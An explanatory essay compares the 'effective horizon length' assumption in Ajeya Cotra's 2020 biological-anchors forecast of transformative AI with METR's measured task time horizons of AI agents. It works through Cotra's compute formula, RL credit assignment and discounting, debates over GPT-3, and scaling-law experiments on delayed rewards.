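# Horizon-length assumptions in AI forecasts and the measured growth of AI agents' task horizons

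## What "horizon" means in training and in testing

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the economy often estimate how much computation it would take to train a capable enough system, and then when someone could afford it. One of the most influential is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. ("TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster.) Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how large such a system would have to be. In the scenarios to which Cotra gave most weight, the largest uncertainty was the "effective horizon length" of the training problem, which is roughly how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it is acting well. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years plausible. Across that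 range, the central estimate of the computation needed ran from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ arithmetic operations, a factor of ten million.

By late 2026 AI systems were completing long tasks, though no developer had multiplied its training budget by anything like that factor. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, gave its estimate for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026): the model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calls this length a horizon too. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing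 fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's horizon is a test result, while the horizon in Cotra's 2020 forecast is a property of a training problem, and no fixed rule converts one into the other. These results therefore don't refute the 2020 cost range by themselves, though they may turn out to be part of a refutation.

### How developers train an agent

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by changing those numbers in many small steps so that its outputs score better on some measure. Researchers count the total arithmetic this takes in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication.

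Today's language models go through two kinds of training. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of one. The text already contains the correct answer, so the network gets feedback at every token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task and developers reward the results. An attempt at a programming task might involve opening files, writing code, running it, reading the error messages and trying again. A model that takes actions with tools in this way is called an agent, and one complete attempt, from start to reward, is called an episode.

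Often the only reward is an outcome reward, a score for the final result, such as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. That one number has to guide changes to the agent's behavior throughout the attempt, but it doesn't show which of several hundred actions made the difference. Researchers call working this out credit assignment, and it gets harder as attempts get longer. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2026 study, gives two reasons: a longer attempt offers more chances to make a mistake, and its success or failure is harder to trace to particular earlier decisions.

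### One job, four horizons

"Horizon" is used in at least four ways, which give different answers for the same job. For example, a skilled programmer might need ten hours to add a feature to unfamiliar software, while an AI agent needs forty minutes, during which it takes 200 actions and reads and writes 60,000 tokens. The job comes with automatic tests, and the agent's developers train it on the job with a single pass-or-fail reward at the end.

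*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the *time horizon*, defines it as the time people typically take to do the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR has people with relevant expertise do each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The job in the example therefore counts as a ten-hour task, and the agent's forty minutes are not part of the calculation. An agent with a ten-hour time horizon should complete about half of such jobs.

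In a later note for METR, one of the original paper's main authors described the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Many readers have taken it to mean how long an AI can keep working by itself, a misreading the note lists first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also rejects this reading, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The labour must be serial, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task; a thousand people could do them at once. METR has in mind something more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

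*Episode length* is how long the attempt lasts. For this job it is forty minutes, 200 actions, or 60,000 tokens, and the choice of unit can change the conclusion. Faster chips would reduce the minutes but not the number of actions. Developers can also reduce the number of actions without changing the job. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports more stable training on Sudoku, a sliding-block puzzle and web navigation when agents could use larger actions that each combined several small ones, or when the overall goal was split into parts.

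The *discount horizon* is a setting inside many RL algorithms. Engineers choose a discount factor between 0 and 1, usually written γ, and a reward that arrives *t* steps after an action counts toward that action with weight γ to the power *t*. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and researchers treat that sum as the number of steps over which the algorithm looks ahead. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, which in the example is half the attempt, or about twenty minutes. The final pass or fail then counts toward the agent's first action with a weight of only about 0.13. With γ = 1, rewards count fully toward every earlier action.

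Engineers sometimes have good reason to set this horizon shorter than the task. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2016) contains a proof that when an agent plans with a picture of its environment estimated from limited data, a shorter planning horizon can produce better behaviour than the true one. (The "effective planning horizon" of that title is a matter of discounting. It is a different thing from Cotra's effective horizon, despite the name.)

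Cotra's *effective horizon*, the hardest of the four to define, is the average amount of experience a model must process before one can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. In an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra described it more simply as what counts as one data point. For a language model in pretraining, that is a word. For a program learning the strategy game StarCraft, it might be a ten-minute game, which ends in a win or a loss. It could also be an hour spent on a maths problem before checking the answer or, for evolution, an animal's whole life, which ends with or without offspring.

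Cotra measured this in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the amount of input or action that a person would take one second to handle, whatever the computer's speed. People read about four words a second, so at four tokens a second the agent's 60,000 tokens come to 15,000 subjective seconds, or a little over four hours. This differs from both the agent's forty minutes and the programmer's ten hours.

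Whether the effective horizon is also 15,000 subjective seconds depends on how the training goes. If the agent learns the job only from the final result, it must process at least one full attempt to learn anything, so the effective horizon is at least that long. If it passes only one attempt in a hundred, nearly all attempts return the same uninformative zero, and the effective horizon rises to 1.5 million subjective seconds (over two weeks) or more. The effective horizon could also be very short, because the model may have learned most of what the job requires, such as writing valid code and understanding error messages, during pretraining, with feedback at every token.

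Cotra saw this last possibility in a 2020 report, which gives the example of a model that handles customer service calls. A cautious estimate would set its effective horizon at the length of a call, a few minutes. Cotra guessed that it would be much shorter, because much of the training would go into producing sensible English, where the horizon is close to a single token, and because one can often judge a reply to a customer before the call ends. So even in the original framework, a long task did not necessarily have a long effective horizon.

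Cotra's written definition of horizon length covers everything that makes it slow to tell good changes from bad ones, including randomness. In conversation with Filan, Cotra separated randomness from delay. An image classifier that is told whether it was right on only 1% of its guesses needs many more images, but it can process them all in parallel. Someone making a pot of coffee has to walk to the kitchen, start the pot, wait and pour before there is anything to judge, even if the final judgement is perfectly reliable. Parallel computation does little to help with this delay, and the remedy is to give proxy rewards for good steps along the way.

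| Quantity | Value for the ten-hour job | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Counts as a 10-hour task | How capable the agent is |
| Episode length | 40 minutes, 200 actions or 60,000 tokens | Faster hardware; fewer or larger actions |
| Discount horizon | 100 actions at γ = 0.99; the whole attempt at γ = 1 | A setting the engineers choose |
| Effective horizon | From under a subjective second to more than two subjective weeks | Earlier training, intermediate rewards, how often the agent succeeds |

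### From a test result to a training cost

Suppose the agent now passes the ten-hour job about half the time. What we can learn from this about the compute needed for long-horizon training depends on how the agent reached that success rate.

The agent's developers may have run many forty-minute attempts and trained only on the final results. If so, the compute they used is direct evidence of how much it takes to learn from delayed rewards. But the agent may instead have trained on tasks that take a person twenty minutes, with the skill carrying over to longer ones. This does happen, at least on a small scale. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* found that agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer and harder ones with no extra training. If the agent learned this way, nobody has done long-horizon training, and the compute it requires remains unknown. A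 forecast that assumed such training would be necessary was still wrong, though its underlying theory of delayed rewards might be sound.

A third possibility is that a long task is effectively a series of shorter ones. In the 2026 essay, Cotra argued that human work gets easier to divide as it gets longer. Debugging one failing test is hard to split among several people, but a project of many months usually splits well, and Cotra suspected that many such projects are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks each. An agent that can do each piece, and keep good enough notes between pieces, could then have a very long time horizon without having learned from a very late reward. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, since people on a big project gain a lot from an overall understanding that isn't written in the notes.

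Inferring test results from training cost needs just as much care. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, quotes Cotra's 2020 definition to explain why AI systems did so much worse on long tasks than on short ones. Companies train mainly on short tasks because these are quick to run and easy to grade, while a long task such as founding a company cannot be practised at anything like the same scale. On this account, AI systems had short time horizons because long tasks had long effective horizons. This explanation is plausible, though the fast growth of time horizons counts somewhat against it. Yet the growth could mean either that late rewards were easier to learn from than people had assumed, or that developers found a way around them. The piece also acknowledges in a footnote that Cotra's definition differs somewhat from the forecasters'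 own.

In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, tried to work out exactly how a task's horizon length predicts the computation needed to learn it, and ended up doubtful. Horizon length here means the length of the feedback loop, which is under a second for balancing a pole on one's hand and months or years for running a company. The researcher's tentative view was that the idea may hold when a model trains directly on the task in question. It gives estimates that are too high when a model first learns from easier or different tasks, and horizon length is also very hard to measure.

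Readers were confused about effective horizon length from the start. After the 2020 report appeared, one reader asked in an online discussion what its units were, because the report defined it as an amount of data but gave it in subjective seconds, and the formula for training compute seemed to need subjective seconds per sample. The formula does use it that way, as the length of one sample. Two other readers disagreed about whether it describes a task or a training run. One thought it describes a task, so that summarising a document has a shorter horizon than working as a personal assistant, however the model learned to do it. The other thought it describes a training run, so that a model trained almost entirely on next-word prediction has a short horizon, whatever it is later used for. The two readings agree for a model trained from scratch on one task, which is the case the report mostly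 considered. They differ when developers pretrain a model on text and then add a little training on long tasks, which is how they build agents today.

Where did the factor of ten million come from, and how much of it does the theory of learning from delayed rewards support? Did developers avoid the extra compute, or was the amount needed never as large as it looked? How much can we infer from METR's measurements about work outside its test tasks, and what changes in the agents made their measured horizons grow so fast? The early forecasts gave dates that were too late, but they rested on many assumptions, and it is unclear how much of the error came from the one about horizon length. If training on long tasks takes less compute than people thought in 2020, agents that pursue goals over days or weeks may arrive sooner than those forecasts implied. How much sooner would they arrive, and how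 dangerous would they be?

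## How the 2020 biological-anchors report priced long horizons

Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a transformative model by multiplying three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, and H is the effective horizon in subjective seconds. The part in brackets is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs. Each data point lasts one effective horizon. For example, if H is a minute and the model needs a million data points, it must process a million subjective minutes, at F operations per subjective second.

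### What goes into the formula

Cotra based F on the human brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten operations. This gives a central figure of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra raised this tenfold, to 10¹⁶, because, as she told Filan, things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. An eye, for example, has many more "megapixels" than a camera and takes much less energy to make. A transformative model could make up some of the difference by doing fewer things than a brain does, but probably not all of it.

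Cotra derived the parameter count, P, from F. Most neural networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and Cotra thought a transformative model would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second to keep up with human speech, reading and reactions. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, which makes P about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

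The report based its estimate of the number of data points on machine learning research. Experiments with language models had shown how much more text a larger network needs, and older theory suggested that the need grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra's central estimate was about 1,700 × P^0.8 data points for a network with P parameters, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. A network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter.

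The estimated number of data points does not depend on the horizon length, H, so a network of a given size needs the same number whether each one is a word or a year. A year contains about thirty million seconds of experience, but the formula counts it as one data point, the same as a single guess at the next word. Doubling the horizon therefore always doubles the training compute. If the model learns something useful partway through a task, the formula can reflect that only through a smaller H. Nearly all the later disagreement about long horizons is about whether this way of counting is reasonable.

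Cotra divided the possible values of H into three cases, each covering a factor of a thousand, and treated every order of magnitude within a case as equally likely. The times below are subjective.

| Case | Range of H | Median H | Central values multiplied | Reported median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
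| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

(In Cotra's text the long case starts at 8.8 hours, which must be a misprint. That is the median of the medium case, and a range from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have a median of about two months. Starting at 1.7 weeks gives both the factor of a thousand and the median of one year that she states.)

Multiplying the central values gives results above the report's medians, by a factor of about 20 in the short case, 7 in the medium case and 2 in the long case. The main reason is that Cotra gave model size, horizon and data requirement each a probability distribution and had a computer sample from all three many thousands of times, rather than multiplying central values. When distributions are lopsided, the median of their product generally differs from the product of their medians.

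Combining distributions doesn't explain why the gap varies from case to case, though. The three ranges of H are equally wide, and each is a thousand times higher than the one before. If the simulation drew H independently of everything else, the medians should also be a factor of a thousand apart, but the reported ones are about a factor of three thousand apart. This is probably due to rounding. Medians of roughly 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ would produce the printed figures if the lowest was rounded down and the highest rounded up. In that case, going from a typical short horizon to a typical long one multiplied the compute by about a million, and the other factor of ten in the report's "10³¹ to 10³⁸" comes from rounding. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the report and its critics, also has the compute rising a thousandfold from each case to the next.

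### From a cost to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so even the short-horizon case would have cost around $100 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. To estimate when a developer could afford the training run, Cotra projected three trends. According to Astral Codex Ten, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that spending on one training run would eventually reach 1% of national GDP.

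She also allowed for possibilities outside the three cases. She put 5% on training taking about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up (with a generous upward adjustment), 10% on a calculation based on the size of the human genome, and 10% on training having to match all the computation animal brains performed over the course of evolution. She put the last 10% on none of these amounts being enough.

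The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra told Filan that the model's median was 2053 and that she had rounded it to 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the date now looks too late, partly because effective computing power grew faster than she had assumed. Cotra never presented the date as precise. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares her estimates of the chance of transformative AI by 2036, which were 2% with conservative settings, 18% as a best guess and 45% with aggressive settings.

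Astral Codex Ten reran the forecast with several more pessimistic inputs, including a tenfold cut in maximum spending. It also dropped the genome calculation and gave each of the other five methods a 20% weight. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but the long-horizon case alone gave a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

H was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, but in the interview with Filan she ranked it second in importance, behind the computing power of the brain. The brain estimate enters the formula twice, through F and P, so a tenfold error in it changes the estimated training compute by a factor of about sixty. It also affects all her other methods. H enters once and only in some of the methods, but she was much less sure of its value.

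### Why the horizon might be years

Cotra's case for long horizons was about transformative AI. She didn't think most useful work required them, and guessed that networks trained on short-horizon problems could automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of paid work, such as telephone support, routine programming, scheduling, and fiddly factory jobs like tying knots and gluing.

Cotra argued that such an AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. It would either be replacing workers in all sorts of jobs, and so have to learn on the job, or be speeding up research so much that human scientists couldn't keep up well enough to teach it. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, is far less efficient than this. It adjusts all the parameters slightly after each batch of data, using the same simple rule. Professional players of the video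 games StarCraft and Dota train for a few years, but by her count DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play and OpenAI's Dota program needed 7,000. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had read for the equivalent of about 3,000 years and was still much less useful than a person in nearly any job involving language.

Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, and Cotra doubted that they would soon design a replacement by hand that learned like a person. She expected them to rely instead on meta-learning, which uses a simple training method to find a network that has its own, better way of learning. The only known example of this working at human level is evolution, which shaped how animals learn over hundreds of millions of generations, each typically lasting months or years. It might therefore take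 months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better, and the effective horizon is defined as that length of time.

The requirement for human-like learning comes partly from the question Cotra chose. She asked about a single model, trained with 2020 methods, that would transform the economy within a few years by itself. She told Filan that a collection of specialised models might do so sooner. A model that had already practised most jobs during training would also have less to learn once it started work. The argument for requiring human-like learning remains nearly as strong for research, where much of the job is dealing with things that nobody knew when the model was trained.

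I find nothing wrong with

 the figures on gradient descent, but they describe networks that started with no knowledge of the task, and they leave open how long it takes to train a better learner. GPT-3 could already pick up a simple task from a few examples in its prompt, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token. That was a limited kind of meta-learning, and it came from feedback at every token.

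The step from generation times to training horizons is the weakest. Selection took a generation because reproduction was evolution's only measure of success, but a researcher comparing two learners can give both an afternoon's exercise and see which does better. Cotra made a similar point elsewhere in the report, that reproduction is a noisy signal and researchers could design environments that test for exactly the behaviour they want. But some kinds of learning, such as mastering a field of research, may only show over months, and the model that learns fastest in an afternoon could stop improving after a week. So evolution gives a reason to think H could be very long, but not much reason to think it must be.

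Combining evolution's horizon with a brain-sized number of parameters raises a further problem. Evolution adjusted the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes, from generation to generation. It didn't set the strength of each synapse, much of which an animal acquires by learning during its life. The long case, however, requires about two year-long data points for each of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, or 650 trillion years of experience in total.

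Cotra's genome calculation avoids this by keeping the long horizon, at about five years, and using only as many parameters as the genome has bytes. The median compute estimate falls to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, about 30,000 times less than in the long case. She doubted that researchers could soon design a brain-sized network with so few parameters. She gave more weight to the idea that the genome indicates how much of an ordinary network's training has to be long-horizon. Roodman (2021), in *Comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, proposed a related two-stage split, in which one stage tunes the settings of the learning process across many lifetimes.

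Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, rejected biological comparisons altogether. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that a human-level AI will too. Brains and computers use energy so differently that you can't infer one figure from the other, and he saw no reason to think computation was different. He also expected new methods to make training less like evolution and more like a childhood, and so require less computation. His objection to biological comparisons is stronger against H than against F. A brain at least shows that a certain amount of computation is enough to run a mind, whereas the length of a generation depends on how quickly an animal grows up and breeds.

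Training on long horizons also takes time, however much computation is available. Cotra imagined several copies of a model competing and cooperating in a rich simulated world, in episodes that each lasted years of subjective time. Developers can run many episodes at once, but they need the results before making the next update. She told Filan that a training run with 100 million data points might process 100,000 at a time and so make 1,000 updates in sequence. If each update had to wait for a one-year episode, training would take 1,000 years at human speed, so the model would have to run about 1,000 times faster than a person to finish within a year.

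### A worked example: learning to learn video games

If meta-learning requires long horizons, researchers may have had so little success with it by 2020 because their models were too small and their horizons too short. Cotra illustrated this by estimating the cost of training a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can.

People need several hours to get good at a new game, and she set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with F at 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and P at 3 × 10⁹ parameters. Such a model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰, data points. Multiplying by 3,600 and by 10¹¹ gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which at 2020 prices would have cost around $200 million. (The expression printed in the report has 10¹¹ where the number of parameters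 should be. Taken literally, it gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a cost of nearly $4 billion, so Cotra must have used 3 × 10⁹ in the actual calculation.)

Nobody was likely to spend $200 million on training a model to pick up video games, so the absence of such a model was no evidence against the theory. Cotra did count its absence as evidence against her genome calculation. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so if the cost depended on genome size, the same model would need only about 7.5 × 10⁸ data points and cost $2 million to $3 million. Researchers could easily have afforded that, and they had tried various kinds of meta-learning without producing anything like it.

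The long-horizon theory was hard to test in 2020. It predicted that experiments would fail at the budgets people had, but so did the simpler theory that meta-learning doesn't work very well. Telling the two apart would have required training a model on a long-horizon task and checking whether it took as much compute as the formula implied.

### When a model learns skills of different lengths

Every real training problem involves several horizons. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game, and strategy over the whole game. A language model has to learn grammar, which shows within a few words, and to keep a character's name the same over 300 pages of a novel. H in the formula is an average over these horizons, and Cotra had heard three opinions about what that average would be.

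Some researchers expected short-horizon training to account for nearly all the training computation. They thought a model that learned to predict what comes next would acquire concepts useful for almost everything, and would then need very little extra training on long tasks. Others thought that a substantial share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, would have to come from long tasks, above all the task of learning a difficult new skill over months or years. Cotra leaned towards this second view when she began her research but was very unsure by the end.

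Even a small share of long data points raises the average substantially. If 1% of them last a year and the rest last a second, the average is nearly four days, which is well into the medium case. For the average to be as low as 32 seconds, no more than about one data point in a million could last a year.

The remaining possibility was that the number of data points falls steadily as their horizons lengthen, because skills learned on short tasks carry over, though imperfectly, to longer ones. Cotra modeled this with ten horizon levels, rising in powers of ten from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years). A fraction q of the data points belongs to the one-second level, the same fraction of the remainder belongs to the ten-second level, and so on, with everything left over going to the last level. A high q means that skills carry over well, so training needs few long data points.

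With q = 0.2, the one-second level gets 20% of the data points, the ten-second level 16%, the hundred-second level 12.8%, and so on, down to about 13% for the 32-year level, which gets all that remain. The average length, weighted by these shares, is 138 million seconds, or 4.4 years. With q = 0.8, the shares are 80%, 16%, 3.2% and so on, and the average is 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes. Cotra reported both averages. The table adds two more values of q and shows the share of all experience that the longest data points take up.

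| q | Average horizon | Share of experience at the 32-year level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 97% |
| 0.5 | 25 days | 89% |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 56% |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | 11% |

The results vary so much because data points at each level are ten times as long as those at the level below, while their number is multiplied by 1 − q. Unless q is at least 0.9, data points get longer faster than they get rarer, and the longest ones dominate. At q = 0.8, only about one data point in two million lasts 32 years, but these make up more than half of all the experience.

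The choice of the longest level therefore also matters a great deal. If the levels stop at a million seconds, or 1.7 weeks, the average falls from 4.4 years to about three days for q = 0.2, and from 15 minutes to about two minutes for q = 0.8. Nobody had measured q or knew where the levels should stop. The model is useful mainly for showing how a modest disagreement about how well skills carry over could change the estimated training compute by several orders of magnitude. Cotra thought differing intuitions on this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

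She described the long case as a cautious "naive default" and gave an 80% probability that it would be enough. But she also listed ways researchers might shorten the horizon, such as human feedback and practice on shorter versions of a task, and she thought it quite plausible that these would cut it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. That would reduce a horizon of several months to hours or days, which is why she gave the medium case the most weight. She was less confident that researchers could reduce it to seconds, which would take a factor of 100,000 or more.

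### The debate over GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 two months before the date on Cotra's report. After training only on next-token prediction, GPT-3 could already translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic. Cotra did not think this counted against long horizons. In a footnote, she wrote that the tasks GPT-3 could do were mostly ones that a person would understand from the description alone and finish in under a minute, which are the tasks a model with a short effective horizon should be good at.

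Some early readers were more impressed by GPT-3. One argued online that it had learned a surprising amount given its short horizon, small size and text-only training data, and that a larger model trained on more than text might be transformative even if the horizon stayed short. This reader assigned probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10% to the short, medium and long cases. Another reader, who assigned them 30%, 40% and 10%, replied that GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time and had seen about 100 million stretches of text that long during training. By the report's own reckoning, it should therefore have been able to learn some tasks with horizons of a couple of thousand tokens.

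That reply is good as far as it goes. A person takes eight or nine minutes to read 2,048 tokens, so nothing GPT-3 did within that limit could have ruled out the medium or long case. But the same reader also made another argument for short horizons, which turned out to be more important. Developers might do nearly all the training on next-token prediction and very little on the long task they cared about, which would keep the average horizon short. GPT-3 made this approach look more promising but did not show that it would work for tasks of hours or days.

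The two readers also put all the weight on the short-horizon case. One got a median date of 2041, about ten years earlier than before, and the other got 2031. Both had also changed other inputs, and those changes evidently mattered about as much as the horizon did.

In a later discussion, another commenter explained why impressive new models did little to settle the question. Everyone expected AI to get better at short tasks, but people who believed in long horizons thought that planning over weeks or months would not come with it "for free". The evidence to look for was improvement on longer tasks that took unexpectedly little extra training after training on shorter ones. This is the right test in principle, but hard to apply, because Cotra's framework allowed for some improvement of that kind and did not specify how much to expect at a given date.

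The same commenter argued for long horizons. If being good at short tasks were enough to make an animal a good long-term planner, bees and mice could easily have evolved into planners, and they haven't. This isn't very strong evidence, since a mouse's brain may be too small for long plans, or a mouse may have little use for them. A reply cited a small piece of evidence on the other side, that larger language models benefited more than smaller ones from being prompted to reason in steps. This suggested that a model might build a long piece of work from short steps, though the examples at the time were only a few steps long.

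In 2021 Filan asked Cotra what would change her mind. She described training a model on a puzzle game that takes a good player about an hour per level and gives no score or other feedback until the level is solved. She expected the hardest part to be getting enough levels to train on. Researchers could then compare the computation used in training with what the formula predicts for an effective horizon of 30 minutes to an hour. If training took much less, she would put a lot more weight on short horizons, whatever the reason. The formula's predictions for a one-hour and a one-second horizon differ by a factor of 3,600, so even a rough measurement could have distinguished them if researchers had some idea how many data points the game required. She said nobody had yet studied the effective horizon directly.

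## Why delayed rewards make learning expensive

Cotra's formula makes training compute proportional to the effective horizon, and the mathematics of reinforcement learning gives some support for this. The extra compute that a late reward requires depends on the training method and the task.

### From a reward to a change in the network

Developers train most large RL systems with some form of policy gradient. A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions, here a neural network that takes in the current situation and gives a probability for each possible action. Training repeats four steps:

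1. The agent attempts the task, drawing each action at random according to the network's probabilities.
2. The attempt ends and the agent gets a reward.
3. For each action in the attempt, the training program works out which small change to the parameters would make that action more likely in that situation.
4. The program multiplies these changes by the reward, adds them up, averages the result over a batch of attempts and moves the parameters slightly in that direction.

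For an attempt with reward r, the sum in step 4 is r × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ). Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the network gave to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π is the change to the parameters from step 3. Usually the program first subtracts the average reward from r, so a worse-than-average attempt makes its actions less likely.

This calculation doesn't identify which action earned the reward. If an agent earns a reward with one brilliant move and 99 indifferent ones, all 100 become more likely. The method still works because indifferent moves appear about as often in bad attempts as in good ones, so their contributions cancel out over many attempts. The estimated direction is therefore right on average, but any single estimate is very noisy. Averaging over a batch divides the variance by the number of attempts, so if the variance of a single estimate doubles, the program needs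 twice as many attempts to get an equally good average.

### Noise from unrelated rewards

Suppose an agent labels pictures one after another, gets a point for each correct label, and is right half the time. If the program credits each point only to the label that earned it, a correct label scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

Now suppose the program credits each point to the last 101 labels, 100 of which had nothing to do with it. Each label's score is then its own point, if it earned one, plus the points from the next 100 labels, which total 50 on average with a standard deviation of 5. A right label scores about 51 and a wrong one about 50, but either could easily be off by 5 or more. Subtracting the average of 50 doesn't reduce this variation. The program would need about 200 right labels and 200 wrong ones for the one-point difference between their average scores to equal two standard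 errors. Crediting each point to the last 401 labels would quadruple the number of unrelated labels and also the number of examples needed, to about 800 of each kind.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, worked this out for algorithms that use a discount factor, where the credit fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed point. They set the discount factor to γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1) and called h the horizon length. (Their h is about twice the discount horizon as usually counted, so γ = 0.99 gives 199 steps instead of 100.) The unrelated rewards then add noise in proportion to γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …, which comes to ¼(h + 1/h − 2), and the variance of the gradient is approximately

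Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise that remains when every reward goes to the right action, for instance because a batch contains unusually difficult pictures. Π determines how much noise each additional step of horizon adds, and depends on how much the rewards vary and how strongly each action affects the parameters. Both are matrices, because the gradient has one entry per parameter, but they can be treated as single numbers here. The part in brackets is 0 at h = 1, about 14 at h = 16 and 254 at h = 256. At long horizons it is nearly h − 2, so the variance and the number of samples needed both follow a straight line with an intercept.

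This result differs from Cotra's formula, in which doubling the horizon always doubles the compute, because it includes an intercept. Suppose Σ is 50 times as large as Π. Increasing h from 1 to 256 then raises the variance only about sixfold, while increasing it from 256 to 512 raises the variance by a factor of 1.8, which is close to doubling.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Hilton and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At each step the agent saw a random digit, chose a label and immediately got a point if it was right. The researchers kept the task the same but worsened the credit assignment by making the learning algorithm spread each point over earlier labels as well, using ten values of h from 1 to 256. They trained networks with about 60,000 to 30 million parameters for 34 million steps each, and counted the steps each network took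 to reach 99% accuracy.

The number of steps closely followed a straight line in h, with an intercept. The fit was worse for larger networks and shorter horizons, and at the shortest horizons the number of steps fell as h rose. The researchers suspected poorly chosen training settings, such as the schedule for the size of each update.

In all the environments tested, the best network size N roughly followed a power law in the available compute C, N = a × C^b. A longer horizon h mostly changed the coefficient a, so that a network of a given size needed more compute. The fitted exponent b also fell, from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256, but the lower figure is probably an underestimate because the larger networks had not trained for long enough at long horizons.

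The fitted equations give a rough idea of how much more training the longer horizon required. The training run for which a network of about a million parameters is the best size was about five times larger at h = 256 than at h = 1. For the smallest network, it was about twice as large. If training had grown in proportion to the horizon, it would have been 256 times larger in both cases.

Differences between tasks were much larger. To use its compute efficiently, a network of the same size needed about 2,000 times more training on a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2 than on labelling digits with h = 1. Earlier work on networks that generate text or images had found a factor of only about 20 between language and small pictures. Hilton and colleagues thought Dota's longer horizon was a plausible reason for the gap. But Dota also differs from digit labelling in nearly every other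 way, including how hard it is to find a good strategy by chance, so the factor of 2,000 doesn't measure the effect of the horizon alone.

They speculated that a task's real horizon depends on how long the rewards are delayed for whatever the agent is currently learning. The horizon could grow during training, as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback. The discount factor would then set only an upper limit on the horizon.

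### Whether the exponent stays the same

Forecasts like Cotra's extrapolate from small networks to one the size of a brain, so they are very sensitive to b, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute. Cotra's data requirement grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which corresponds to a b of about 0.56. Hilton and colleagues found values from 0.40 to 0.80 across their environments and didn't trust the exact figures.

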